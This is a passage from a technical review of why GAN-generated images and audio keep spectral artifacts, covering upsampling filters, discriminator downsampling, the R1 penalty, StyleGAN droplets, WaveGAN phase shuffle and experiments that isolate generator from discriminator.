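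They then added a loss term that penalized errors in the reduced spectrum, and tried one or three layers after the upsampling step, with filters from 3×3 to 11×11. A single 3×3 layer did not correct the spectrum even when the new term had a large weight, and neither did three. Three 5×5 layers removed most of the error.

The lack of high frequencies after interpolation may partly reflect the loss. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, 2020) points out that squared error gives only weak gradients for faint frequencies, which in photographs are the high ones. Halving an image's resolution can also discard fine detail that no decoder could recover. The excess of high frequencies after transposed convolution is harder to attribute to the loss, since squared error penalizes it. The architecture doesn't force this excess either, because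 a 3×3 transposed convolution with suitable weights can reproduce bilinear interpolation.

The filter-size tests show what each filter can achieve when the loss measures the spectrum directly, not what it would learn from a discriminator. The success of the 5×5 layers also weakens the claim that convolutional generators cannot produce a correct spectrum. Schwarz and colleagues later found that learnable filters can compensate for the effects of upsampling if they are trained with a spectral loss.

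Some of the best recent evidence for the generator's role comes from music. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Afchar and colleagues (2025) predicted where an audio network's spectrum should have peaks from the strides alone. Encodec, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound, upsamples with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together enlarge the signal by a factor of 320. The formula gives $320/2+1=161$ possible peaks, and the spectra inside the network showed peaks at the predicted places.

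Afchar and colleagues then trained another such network, DAC, four times: twice on the same music collection with different random seeds, and twice on different collections. The peaks appeared in the same places each time, with slightly different heights. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues used this regularity in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) to recognize generated songs even after their speed had been changed. On a logarithmic scale, a speed change shifts the whole pattern of peaks without altering its structure.

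The prediction concerns where the peaks occur. Their height depends on the learned filters, so better training could still shrink them. Afchar and colleagues argued that a kernel with only a few weights is unlikely to remove them all, because its spectrum varies too slowly to cancel narrow peaks. Their derivation leaves out nonlinear operations and skip connections, so they relied on experiments for those.

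Pons and colleagues tested how far training compensates for upsampling artifacts by training large networks to separate a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds, using an ordinary reconstruction loss. Networks with transposed convolutions scored 5.35 decibels on a standard measure of separation quality, compared with 5.17 for nearest-neighbour interpolation and 4.62 for linear interpolation. Training had therefore overcome most of the problem seen in the untrained networks. In informal listening, however, they still heard tones from the transposed convolutions, especially in silent passages and in sounds unlike the training data, but none from the interpolating networks.

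Interpolation leaves other artifacts. *dCoNNear* (2025) reports that in networks that simulate human hearing, a pure 1 kHz tone produced spurious peaks with every upsampling method tested, including nearest-neighbour interpolation, even after training. Mathematically, nearest-neighbour interpolation should produce such peaks, because copying neighbours cancels the spectral copy of the signal's average but only weakens the copies of other frequencies.

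### Three StyleGANs with different filters

Frank and colleagues varied the upsampling in a complete GAN. They trained three StyleGANs on photographs of bedrooms, 256 pixels square. The first enlarged its grids by nearest-neighbour copying. The second used StyleGAN's standard method, which copies and then blurs with the weights 1, 2, 1, and the third blurred more strongly with 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The more strongly the network smoothed, the fainter the grid in the average spectrum became. Ridge regression, the weighted-sum classifier that had made no errors on StyleGAN's large faces, also became less accurate:

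| Upsampling filter | Accuracy on cosine coefficients | Accuracy on pixels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nearest-neighbour | 98.24% | 74.77% |
| Bilinear (1, 2, 1) | 85.96% | 62.13% |
| Binomial (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 84.20% | 52.64% |

The large drop from the first row to the second ties the artifacts to upsampling in a real GAN. The difference between the last two rows on cosine coefficients is small, and each filter had only one trained network. Smoothing did not make the images undetectable, since a small convolutional network still separated real from generated bedrooms with 100% accuracy in all three cases. Frank and colleagues also fitted a classifier that had to rely on few frequencies, and the frequencies it used for the binomial network still formed a grid.

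However, both explanations of the artifacts predict this result. If the discriminator failed to correct spectral errors, each generator would keep the errors its upsampling tends to produce, so changing the filter would change which errors remain. The experiment shows that the pattern comes from the upsampling, but it doesn't explain why training did not remove it.

### Filters that cannot treat neighbouring frequencies separately

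Khayatkhoei and Elgammal looked for the limitation in the convolutions. They objected to blaming the copied spectrum because a filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already present. If upsampling left the new upper half of the spectrum empty, the next filter would have nothing there to shape. In their view, the filters need the copies but shape them too crudely.

Nonlinear operations can also create new frequencies. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes an upturn at the end of the spectrum in generators whose last upsampling step does not insert zeros, and links it to these operations. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal set this effect aside by studying small changes to the weights. For almost any setting of the weights, a small enough change does not switch any ReLU on or off, so only the filters can alter the output spectrum.

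Consider a filter of $k$ by $k$ weights on a grid of $d$ by $d$ positions. The filter's spectrum has $d^2$ coefficients, but the filter has only $k^2$ weights. On a 128×128 grid, a 5×5 filter sets 16,384 coefficients with 25 numbers, so the coefficients cannot vary independently. To calculate how strongly they are tied together, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal start with an imaginary filter as large as the grid, whose coefficients are all independent. The real filter keeps a $k$ by $k$ corner of it and replaces the rest with zeros. Cutting out a corner in this way blurs the spectrum and mixes each coefficient with its neighbours. For two diagonally adjacent frequencies $U$ and $V$, the correlation is

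$$|\mathrm{corr}(U,V)|=\frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2\sin^2(\pi/d)}$$

A value of 0 means the filter can set the two frequencies independently, and a value of 1 means they always change together. For a 5×5 filter, the formula gives about 0.23 on an 8×8 grid, 0.73 on a 16×16 grid and 0.995 on a 128×128 grid.

This matters because only the last layers, which work on large grids, can produce high frequencies other than by copying. Every layer can influence low frequencies, and the early layers can do so on small grids, where neighbouring frequencies are nearly independent. The filters that act on low frequencies also combine into a much wider filter than those that act on high frequencies. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal concluded that convolutional generators are biased against learning high frequencies.

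The rise from 0.23 to 0.995 makes the limitation look more severe than it is. Adjacent frequencies on a 128×128 grid are 16 times closer together, in cycles per pixel, than adjacent frequencies on an 8×8 grid. For two frequencies 16 steps apart along each axis of the larger grid, the general form of the theorem again gives 0.23. The last layers can therefore treat widely separated frequencies differently, but not close neighbours. This seriously limits their ability to remove narrow peaks, such as those left by zero insertion. It explains less about the overall slope of the spectrum, because the spectrum of photographs changes smoothly at high frequencies and a smooth filter could follow it.

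Large GANs can nevertheless generate very fine details. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal attribute this partly to resolution. If a bird's feathers change from white to black 64 times across a picture, the pattern is at the Nyquist frequency in an image 128 pixels wide, but at a fairly low frequency in one 1,024 pixels wide. To check that the bias persists at high resolution, they trained StyleGAN2 on 1,024-pixel images of Koch snowflakes, fractal shapes with detail at every scale. The network matched the low frequencies much more accurately than the high ones.

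### Images with their frequencies swapped

High frequencies are faint in photographs, and a GAN might reproduce them poorly for that reason alone. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal tested this by moving the main content of the images to high frequencies. They multiplied every image by $\cos(\pi(x+y))$, which is 1 on the white squares of a chessboard and −1 on the black ones. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a plain bright area becomes a fine checkerboard. The multiplication swaps low and high frequencies, and repeating it restores the original image exactly. The shifted images therefore contain the same information, and a model with no bias toward particular frequencies should learn them as well as the originals.

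They trained three GANs (ProGAN, StyleGAN2 and WGAN-GP, a simpler convolutional design) on CelebA faces and on bedrooms, all at 128 pixels. They shifted the generated images back before computing the FID, so the scores are comparable. The table gives averages over three training runs. Its last column shows a further experiment, in which they also shifted the generator's output before it reached the discriminator.

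| GAN and images | Original images | Shifted images | Shifted images, generator output also shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WGAN-GP, faces | 20.97 | 328.72 | 20.70 |
| ProGAN, faces | 8.66 | 23.12 | 17.91 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 6.08 | 343.57 | 7.17 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 55.14 | 283.02 | 59.81 |
| ProGAN, bedrooms | 36.65 | 69.03 | 54.64 |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | 22.49 | 260.84 | 67.85 |

All three GANs did worse on shifted images, and two failed almost completely. The drop can't be due to high frequencies being faint, because they carried most of the power in these images. ProGAN did far better than the other two. The upsampling rule alone doesn't explain this, since the WGAN-GP generator also used nearest-neighbour copying.

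Comparing the first two columns does not isolate the generator, because the shift also changes the discriminator's input. A discriminator that handles checkerboards poorly would give any generator poor guidance. The last column separates the two networks better. For this shift, the modification multiplies each pixel of the generator's output by a fixed 1 or −1, so the generator only has to produce ordinary faces or bedrooms while the discriminator still sees shifted images. StyleGAN2's score on faces fell from 343.57 to 7.17, nearly as good as its score on the original images. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal concluded that the discriminator can guide a capable generator towards high frequencies and that the bias lies mainly in the generator.

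Their results support this more strongly for WGAN-GP and StyleGAN2 than for ProGAN. The generator has the same task in the first and last columns, and only the discriminator's input differs, so a gap between them suggests that the discriminator is responsible. For WGAN-GP the gap is small. For ProGAN, more than half of the increase in FID remained on both faces and bedrooms after the generator no longer had to produce the high frequencies itself. StyleGAN2's FID on bedrooms was also still three times as high as on the original images.

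The experiment also gave the discriminator an unusually strong high-frequency signal. In the shifted images, the high frequencies contain the face itself, so a discriminator that ignored them would miss almost everything. In an ordinary photograph, the high frequencies are thousands of times weaker than the low ones, and a discriminator that can detect a strong checkerboard pattern may still give almost no weight to a faint one.

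## The case that the discriminator gives too weak a signal against them

The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient, so an error can also persist because that gradient is too weak to correct it. In one version of this explanation, the discriminator loses fine detail when it shrinks the image, so information about the error never reaches its output. In the other, the discriminator can detect the error, but its score depends on the error so little that correcting it would barely reduce the generator's loss.

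### Fine detail lost in downsampling

In *SSD-GAN*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) changed the amplitude of various high-frequency bands in 1,000 real images and averaged the output of StyleGAN's discriminator over each altered set. The average stayed roughly the same unless they changed a wide band. A generator trained against this discriminator would gain little by getting a narrow band right.

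Changes in individual images can cancel out in an average. Also, the test measured the output of a finished discriminator. Schwarz and colleagues pointed out that this differs from the gradients the generator learns from during training.

Chen and colleagues blamed the discriminator's downsampling. Some discriminators, including StyleGAN's, blur their feature maps before shrinking them, which removes high frequencies. Others shrink without blurring, and aliasing then turns fine detail into false coarse detail. To illustrate this, they sharpened a photograph and shrank both the original and the sharpened version. When they blurred before average pooling, the spectra of the two small images hardly differed. Average pooling alone produced false patterns, for example on a shirt. Each further downsampling step widens the band of lost frequencies.

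A checkerboard shows the loss at its most extreme. If its pixels alternate between +1 and −1, every 2×2 patch contains two of each, and average pooling gives

$$\frac{(+1)+(-1)+(-1)+(+1)}{4}=0$$

Averaging each four-pixel patch gives the same result for a checkerboard as for plain grey with the value 0 everywhere, even if the checkerboard's contrast is ten times higher. Backpropagation through the average gives all four pixels an equal share of the gradient, so the gradient can make the whole patch lighter or darker but cannot strengthen or weaken the checkerboard.

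Chen and colleagues also trained a standard GAN on a dataset of a single 16×16 checkerboard. The generator only had to ignore its random input and always produce the same picture, but after 10,000 training steps it had not learned to do so.

### What a filter and a rectifier can preserve

Discriminators do not pool raw pixels, however. A convolution and a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, normally come first. Suppose that the convolution has learned the filter

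$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This filter gives zero on flat areas and on straight horizontal or vertical edges. On the checkerboard, its response alternates between +1 and −1:

| Step | Plain grey | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Filter response in a 2×2 patch | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| After the rectifier | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| After average pooling | 0 | 0.5 |

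Without the rectifier, the average would again be zero. The discriminators of ProGAN and StyleGAN use a "leaky" rectifier, which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of removing them, so the average is 0.4. Later blurring removes little of this signal, because the pooled grid now represents the pattern's strength at a coarse scale.

Training still has to find such a filter, which is harder if the pattern is faint. Suppose a filter also responds to brightness, so that a bright area gives 0.5 and a faint checkerboard alternately adds and subtracts 0.01. The responses, 0.51 and 0.49, are both positive, so the rectifier leaves them unchanged and their average is 0.5, the same as without the pattern. The rectifier helps only if the pattern pushes some responses below zero. Downsampling is therefore likely, but not certain, to lose faint detail.

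The details of the checkerboard experiment support this. The discriminator had 128 filters and a rectifier before its first pooling step, so it could have recorded the pattern. Chen and colleagues also trained a modified GAN with a small added classifier of the image's spectrum, and it reproduced the checkerboard. No gradient passes through the added classifier, which only changes how much weight each image gets in training. The direction of every correction still came from the ordinary discriminator, which still downsampled the images. Since that discriminator could guide the generator to a checkerboard, the standard GAN's failure doesn't show that the information was lost.

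Chen and colleagues also tried lossless downsampling in the discriminator of SNGAN, a GAN that limits how strongly each discriminator layer can amplify its input. They used a wavelet transform, which turns each 2×2 patch into four numbers, stored in separate channels, from which the patch can be rebuilt exactly. The FID worsened on all three datasets, rising slightly on two and from 25.87 to 148.05 on 128-pixel bedrooms, which suggests that lost information was not the main obstacle to good images. The researchers suspected that the retained detail, including noise, made it harder for the network to learn what the images depict. But the FID is a poor measure of the spectrum, so the spectrum may still have improved.

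### Discriminators that react strongly to fine detail

Other researchers concluded that discriminators respond too strongly to high frequencies. In *F-Drop&Match*, Yamaguchi and Kanai (2021) added a single striped wave to an image, measured how much the discriminator's output changed, and repeated this for every frequency. They tested an SNGAN trained on faces and StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets, trained on cats. Both discriminators reacted strongly to high-frequency waves. Yamaguchi and Kanai argued that a generator can therefore raise its score by adding high-frequency perturbations instead of making its images more realistic.

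Their test used waves of equal strength at every frequency. In a photograph 512 pixels wide, a wave of 256 cycles typically has 1/256 the magnitude of a wave of one cycle. The test therefore measured the discriminator's reaction to high-frequency waves far stronger than natural ones. Chen and colleagues changed the faint high frequencies already in the photographs, so a discriminator could behave as both papers describe.

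A second study, which used high frequencies of natural strength, is harder to reconcile with a blind discriminator. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, trained an SNGAN on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs, then replaced the high frequencies of real images with those of either another real image or a generated one. Both replacements mismatch the coarse and fine parts of the picture, so the comparison isolates the effect of where the fine part came from. The discriminator gave lower scores on average when the fine part came from a generated image, at every boundary they tried between low and high frequencies.

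This SNGAN's discriminator therefore detected the generator's high-frequency errors, but the errors remained after training. Li and colleagues concluded that the discriminator uses high frequencies as a shortcut, which distracts training from the content of the images. The result may not apply to large images. In an image 32 pixels wide, the finest wave along an axis has only 16 cycles, so it is much stronger than the finest wave in an image 1,024 pixels wide. SNGAN also pools without blurring, unlike StyleGAN.

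Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a property called spectral bias. This does not by itself predict that discriminators will neglect fine detail, because spectral bias concerns how fast the output changes as the input changes, while fine detail concerns how fast brightness changes across an image. Both Li and colleagues and Schwarz and colleagues make this distinction. For example, a network could multiply the pixels by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern and add up the results. It would respond only to the highest frequency in the image, yet its output would be a linear function of the pixels, which varies as slowly as a function can without being constant. Spectral bias could still matter for faint patterns, because a discriminator can use them only if a very small change in the image produces a large change in the score.

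### Why faint frequencies count for little

Schwarz and colleagues derived why squared error gives so little weight to faint frequencies. Take a row of $N$ pixels, and let $\varepsilon_n$ be the difference between the generated and the correct value at pixel $n$. Let $E_k$ be the Fourier transform of these differences, without the factor $1/N$. Writing out its squared magnitude and adding over all frequencies gives

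$$\sum_{k}|E_k|^2=\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\varepsilon_n\varepsilon_m\sum_{k}e^{-2\pi i\,k(n-m)/N}=N\sum_{n}\varepsilon_n^2$$

The last step holds because the inner sum over $k$ equals $N$ when $n=m$, and its terms cancel to zero otherwise. Dividing by $N$ gives Parseval's theorem:

$$\sum_{n}\varepsilon_n^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}|E_k|^2$$

The squared error over the pixels is therefore also a sum over frequencies, in which each frequency contributes in proportion to the square of its absolute error. Suppose one wave has magnitude 100 and another has magnitude 1, and the generator gets both wrong by 10%. The errors are 10 and 0.1, and their squares are 100 and 0.01, so the error in the strong wave adds 10,000 times as much to the total. Leaving out the weak wave altogether would add only as much as a 1% error in the strong one.

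These comparisons are between single waves. If power falls as $1/f^2$, all the waves between 256 and 512 cycles together have about as much power as all those between 16 and 32 cycles. Squared error therefore penalizes a moderate error across a broad band of fine detail, but it gives little weight to an isolated peak or a narrow band. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in StyleGAN's discriminator, which responded only when they changed a wide band. Squared error also gives little weight to broad errors close to the highest frequencies, where the faces that Dzanic and colleagues measured had even less power than the $1/f^2$ rule predicts.

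A small loss doesn't by itself make correction slow. If training could adjust every pixel freely, each gradient step would shrink the error at every frequency by the same percentage, because the gradient is proportional to the error. But training adjusts the generator's shared weights, and a change that improves one frequency often harms another. When that happens, training usually improves the stronger frequency.

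All of this is proved for squared error and only suggests what a discriminator might do. A discriminator has no correct image to compare with, and the strength of a frequency is irrelevant to the ideal discriminator. Amplifying the high frequencies of all images a thousandfold, both real and generated, would change the two probability densities by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore the ideal discriminator's output, would stay the same. If actual discriminators neglect faint frequencies, the cause must lie in their architecture or training.

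Some evidence suggests that discriminators have trouble detecting low-magnitude frequency content. Schwarz and colleagues tested discriminators in isolation and found that the difficulty was low magnitude, not high frequency as such. Frank and colleagues' weighted-sum classifier also worked well only on rescaled frequency coefficients. An ordinary discriminator receives pixels, so it has to learn such a rescaling for itself.

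### Training that stops short of equilibrium

The ideal discriminator is part of an equilibrium that real training doesn't reach, as Wang and colleagues noted. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) used a very small example to show how training can miss the equilibrium.

In an example from Mescheder and colleagues, every "image" is a single number and the only real image is 0. The generator always outputs the number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives a number $x$ the score $\psi x$. The equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, but with infinitely small training steps, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes. If training starts at $\theta=1$ and $\psi=0$, the pair moves around a circle. As the discriminator's slope $\psi$ grows, it pushes the generator towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past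 0 to the other side. Mescheder and colleagues found that training in alternating steps circles in the same way. With the non-saturating loss that most GANs use, infinitely small steps lead to the equilibrium, but extremely slowly.

"Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?" traces unstable training to data that lie on a low-dimensional surface in image space. Training then doesn't force the discriminator's gradient to zero in directions that lead off the surface, even when the generator matches the data exactly. The weakest frequencies in photographs may behave like these directions, since real images hardly vary along them.

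If training circled instead of converging, the generator would overshoot and undershoot in turn, and its error would vary from run to run depending on where in the circle training stopped. The errors that Dzanic and colleagues found in faces, and Afchar and colleagues in music, are more regular than that, so failure to converge explains why some error remains but not why it takes this regular form.

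The standard remedy for the circling may itself weaken the signal against faint errors. Mescheder and colleagues proposed the R1 penalty, which the discriminator pays for steep slopes at real images:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{real}}}\left[\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2\right]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the discriminator's score before it becomes a probability, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shirvani explains that the penalty is meant to address a slope that is not zero when the generator already matches the real images, which keeps the generator moving. In the one-number example, the penalty turns the circle into a path that reaches the equilibrium. For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence only when training starts close to the equilibrium, and only if the generator can produce the real distribution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern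 GAN Baseline* (2025) combines R1 with the same penalty on generated images, and it also proves convergence only near the equilibrium.

A limit on slopes is a limit on how much a small change in an image can change the score. A simplified discriminator shows what this could do to faint frequencies. Let the score be a weighted sum of pixels, $s(x)=w\cdot x$, and let $m$ be the average real image minus the average generated image. When scores are close to zero, the discriminator's objective $V$ is approximately $-\log 4+\tfrac12\,w\cdot m$. After subtracting the penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w\|^2$, the best choice is $w=m/(2\gamma)$. The average score of real images then exceeds that of generated images by

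$$w\cdot m=\frac{\|m\|^2}{2\gamma}=\frac{1}{2\gamma N}\sum_k|M_k|^2$$

where $M_k$ is the Fourier transform of $m$ and the last step is Parseval's theorem. The penalized discriminator weights frequencies exactly as squared error does. Without the penalty, it could make $w$ as large as it liked in a faint direction, and so respond to a faint difference as strongly as to any other.

This calculation covers only differences between average images, such as a grid in the same position every time, and real discriminators are not weighted sums. It shows how a penalty could make a discriminator neglect faint errors, but not that this happens in practice. Training the same GAN with several values of $\gamma$ and comparing the spectra would test whether it does. The StyleGAN2 paper, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), used $\gamma=10$ for most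 networks and 100 for some, and reported that the best value varied considerably between datasets. The R1 penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because Odena and colleagues described checkerboards in GAN images two years before R1 appeared.

### Droplets in StyleGAN images

Karras and colleagues also studied a visible flaw in the original StyleGAN, a blob resembling a drop of water that appears in most of its images. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) likewise reports such blobs in nearly all generated faces. The blob first forms inside the generator at a resolution of about 64×64 and gets stronger at each higher resolution. Karras and colleagues found its persistence "puzzling, as the discriminator should be able to detect it".

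They traced the blobs to a normalization step in the generator. This step rescales each grid of values, called a feature map, to a fixed average and spread, which erases information about the maps' relative strengths. They proposed that the generator had learned to get around this by creating a spike, a very large value in a small part of the map. For example, if the values in a 64×64 map have a spread of about 1, normalization barely changes them. If one value is 1,000, the spread rises to about 16, and normalization makes the others about 16 times smaller. The generator can therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by varying the spike, which shows up in the image as a blob.

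When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization, the droplets disappeared. In rare cases, perhaps one image in a thousand, the original generator had failed to produce a droplet, and those images were badly corrupted. This may explain why training kept the droplets even if the discriminator penalized them, because a small change to the generator that weakened the droplet would have spoiled the rest of the picture and lowered the score much more than the droplet did. Karras and colleagues did not report how the discriminator responded to droplets, so it may have failed to detect them. A redesigned generator without droplets had an FID of 4.39, compared with 4.40 for the original, so the droplets had almost no effect on the usual measure of image quality.

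Besides droplets, which are not a high-frequency pattern, the paper describes a lack of fine detail. Images from an intermediate version of the generator looked like sharpened 512-pixel images rather than true 1,024-pixel ones. Karras and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small, so they doubled the number of feature maps in the higher-resolution layers of both networks. The highest-resolution layers then contributed much more to the image, and the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84. Because they enlarged both networks at once, the result doesn't show whether the generator had been too small to produce fine detail or the discriminator too small to penalize its absence.

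### Tones that an audio discriminator found too easily

*Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) raised the opposite concern about audio, that the discriminator detected upsampling artifacts too well. The paper introduced WaveGAN, which generates about one second of sound at a time using transposed convolutions that each lengthen the signal fourfold. In untrained networks, these layers produced sharp peaks at multiples of 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, and the trained network's output often contained a noise with a pitch close to the note B.

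Real speech and music also contain such frequencies, so a discriminator can't reject a sound just for containing them. But the artifact always has the same phase, so its peaks fall at the same positions in every generated clip. Donahue and colleagues reasoned that the discriminator could follow "a trivial policy" of rejecting everything with these peaks, and that the generator would then learn little about making words. Their countermeasure, phase shuffle, shifts the values in each discriminator layer by a small random number of positions, so the exact phase is no longer a reliable clue.

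Donahue and colleagues tested phase shuffle on spoken digits using the inception score, which is higher when a trained classifier recognizes the digits with confidence and all ten occur equally often. The score runs from 1 to 10, and real test recordings scored 8.01. Phase shuffle with shifts of up to two positions raised WaveGAN's score from 4.12 to 4.67, while dropout, which makes a network's task harder by switching off random units, lowered it to 3.93. Phase shuffle therefore helped WaveGAN, whereas general interference with the discriminator did not. In a version of the model that generates pictures of the sound's spectrum over time, phase shuffle lowered the score from 6.03 to 3.71. The score measures whether the digits are recognizable, not how strong the tones are, and Donahue and colleagues inferred the trivial policy from the design of the network without checking what the discriminator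 had learned.

If their account is right, a generator can fail to remove an artifact that the discriminator detects easily. Another of their experiments suggests that part of the obstacle was in the generator. They added a single 512-sample filter to the end of the generator and trained the two together. The filters learned for speech and for birdsong both suppressed the artifacts' frequencies. The filters' only training signal came from the discriminator, so that signal carried information about the artifacts, and a filter of this length could use it. The filter did not make the digits easier to recognize. The inception score was 3.92 with it and 4.12 without it.

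## Experiments that test the generator and the discriminator separately

Either network in a GAN can be responsible for an error that survives training, and the finished images do not show which one. In 2021, two research groups published experiments that change one network while leaving the other alone, or that replace one with something simpler. The experiments address disagreement over whether a convolutional generator can produce a natural spectrum at all, and whether a discriminator can detect a spectral error and correct it.

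### Changing only the last upsampling step

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, looked for counterexamples to the claim that convolutional generators cannot reproduce the high-frequency spectrum of photographs. They reasoned that, because of the Nyquist limit, a layer that works on a 64×64 grid cannot represent the highest frequencies of a 128×128 image, so errors in those frequencies should depend mainly on the last upsampling step. They changed that step and kept the rest of the generator, the loss and the discriminator the same.

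The experiments used three GANs (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) with the same architecture but different losses, trained on CelebA faces at 128 pixels. The original versions upsample by transposed convolution with 4×4 filters. In the modified versions, the last upsampling step enlarges the grid by zero insertion, nearest-neighbour copying or bilinear interpolation, then applies either one convolution with a 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 filter or three convolutions with 5×5 filters. This gives twelve variants of each GAN, for a total of 39 trained networks including the three originals.

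Every network whose last step inserted zeros, including the originals, had the wrong spectrum at the highest frequencies. Of the 24 networks that interpolated, 22 had spectra that matched those of the real photographs. Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared the average spectra by eye because no standard measure existed. The count depends on how close a match they required, since they describe three of the 24 as imperfect. Two LSGANs with 3×3 filters had uneven curves, and a DCGAN with three convolutions after nearest-neighbour copying did not match well.

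They also checked the result with the nearest-neighbours classifier of Dzanic and colleagues. For each GAN, they trained it on 100 photographs and 100 images from the original version, then applied it to images from the modified versions. The table gives the share of generated images that it recognized as generated:

| Last upsampling step | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero insertion, 5×5 filter | 84.82% | 88.16% | 99.75% |
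| Zero insertion, 7×7 filter | 97.23% | 95.66% | 99.94% |
| Nearest-neighbour, 5×5 filter | 0.09% | 0.34% | 0.14% |
| Bilinear, 5×5 filter | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The rate stayed below 0.5% for all 24 interpolating networks. A support vector machine that used the whole reduced spectrum, as Durall and colleagues had done, did little better, recognizing 10.85% of the images from one interpolating LSGAN and about 1% or less from the others.

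These rates show that the modified GANs no longer made the original GANs' particular error, but not that the new spectra were correct. If a detector has learned that generated images have too much power at high frequencies, it will also accept as real an image that has too little. The detectors' training data also included no images from the modified GANs, so the test does not show whether a detector trained on such images could recognize them.

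The results on photographs of bedrooms were much the same. StarGAN, which alters faces, was an exception. At 256 pixels, the classifier recognized none of its images when the last step was bilinear, but 52.06% when it was nearest-neighbour and 64.3% when it inserted zeros. Chandrasegaran and colleagues did not investigate why the two kinds of interpolation gave different results. They also found no high-frequency discrepancy in CRN and IMLE, two existing generators of street scenes trained on images from a computer game. Both are convolutional but train without a discriminator.

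Chandrasegaran and colleagues found many counterexamples to the claim of impossibility, and one would have been enough to refute it. They did not claim that changing the last step always works, and there is evidence that it does not. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation, yet Schwarz and colleagues found a peak at the highest frequencies of its images. According to *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, replacing zero insertion in the last step largely removes the discrepancy in how the spectrum falls off, but an upturn remains at the very end.

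The better spectra did not bring better FIDs. For DCGAN and LSGAN, every variant with zero insertion had a better FID than every variant with interpolation. With one 5×5 filter, DCGAN's FID was 69.14 after zero insertion, 84.65 after bilinear interpolation and 87.52 after copying. Choosing between these generators by FID would therefore have kept the spectral error. The generators were also far weaker than the StyleGAN2 that Khayatkhoei and Elgammal later trained on CelebA faces of the same size.

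### A correct setting that training did not find

The experiment also bears on the training signal, because some of the zero-insertion generators could have produced the same images as the interpolating ones. Since copying amounts to zero insertion with the filter (1, 1), copying a row and then applying a filter with weights $p,q,r,s,t$ has the same effect as zero insertion followed by the six weights

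$$p,\quad p+q,\quad q+r,\quad r+s,\quad s+t,\quad t$$

In two dimensions, a 5×5 filter after copying corresponds in the same way to a 6×6 filter after zero insertion, which fits inside a 7×7 filter if the extra weights are zero. Apart from possible differences at the edges of the image, the generator with zero insertion and a 7×7 filter could therefore do everything the generator with copying and a 5×5 filter could. Both generators trained against the same discriminator design with the same loss. The detector recognized 97.23% of the images from the DCGAN with zero insertion and 0.09% of the images from the DCGAN with copying.

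The filters in these generators were therefore large enough to remove the error, but training did not reach weights that would do so. The discriminator's gradient may have been too weak to push the filters there, or the weights may have been hard to find. After zero insertion, a filter cancels the copy of the average at the Nyquist frequency only if its weights satisfy an exact balance, whereas interpolation satisfies that balance before training begins. Telling these explanations apart requires giving the generator a better signal and checking whether training then reaches those weights.

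### Training a generator on known images

Schwarz and colleagues tested the generator separately by removing the discriminator. They took ten images, paired each with a fixed list of random numbers, and trained a generator to turn each list into its image. The loss was the squared difference between the generated and correct pixels, so the training signal reflected every error in the output. The network was ProGAN's generator with fewer channels, at 64×64 pixels.

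One experiment compared four upsampling methods in networks with similar numbers of parameters: bilinear interpolation, nearest-neighbour copying, zero insertion and reshaping. Reshaping takes the values at one position in four channels and arranges them as a 2×2 block in a single larger grid, so it adds no fixed values and all the new pixels come from learned filters.

Fine detail in photographs is also faint, so Schwarz and colleagues made artificial images whose spectra had two equally strong peaks, one near 10% of the highest frequency and one near 80%. They produced the images by applying the inverse Fourier transform to these spectra with random phases. They ran the same tests on small CelebA faces.

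On the artificial images, the generators with interpolation learned the low-frequency peak before the high-frequency one. The generator with nearest-neighbour copying eventually matched both peaks, but the one with bilinear interpolation had trouble with the high-frequency peak throughout training. The generators with zero insertion and reshaping learned both peaks at about the same speed, but they had a large error at the highest frequency, which corresponds to a checkerboard. None of the four matched the faint frequencies between the peaks well, as Parseval's theorem would suggest for a squared-error loss.

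When Schwarz and colleagues trained the bilinear generator on a photograph with the low frequencies removed, its output still had too little fine detail. Its bias toward smooth images therefore did not depend on the high frequencies being faint. This supports the view that the choice of upsampling method biases a generator. The bias differs between methods, so it is not a general property of convolutional generators.

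They then added a second term to the loss, which compares the logarithms of the reduced spectra:

$$L_S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left(\log\tilde S_{\text{gen}}(k)-\log\tilde S_{\text{real}}(k)\right)^2$$

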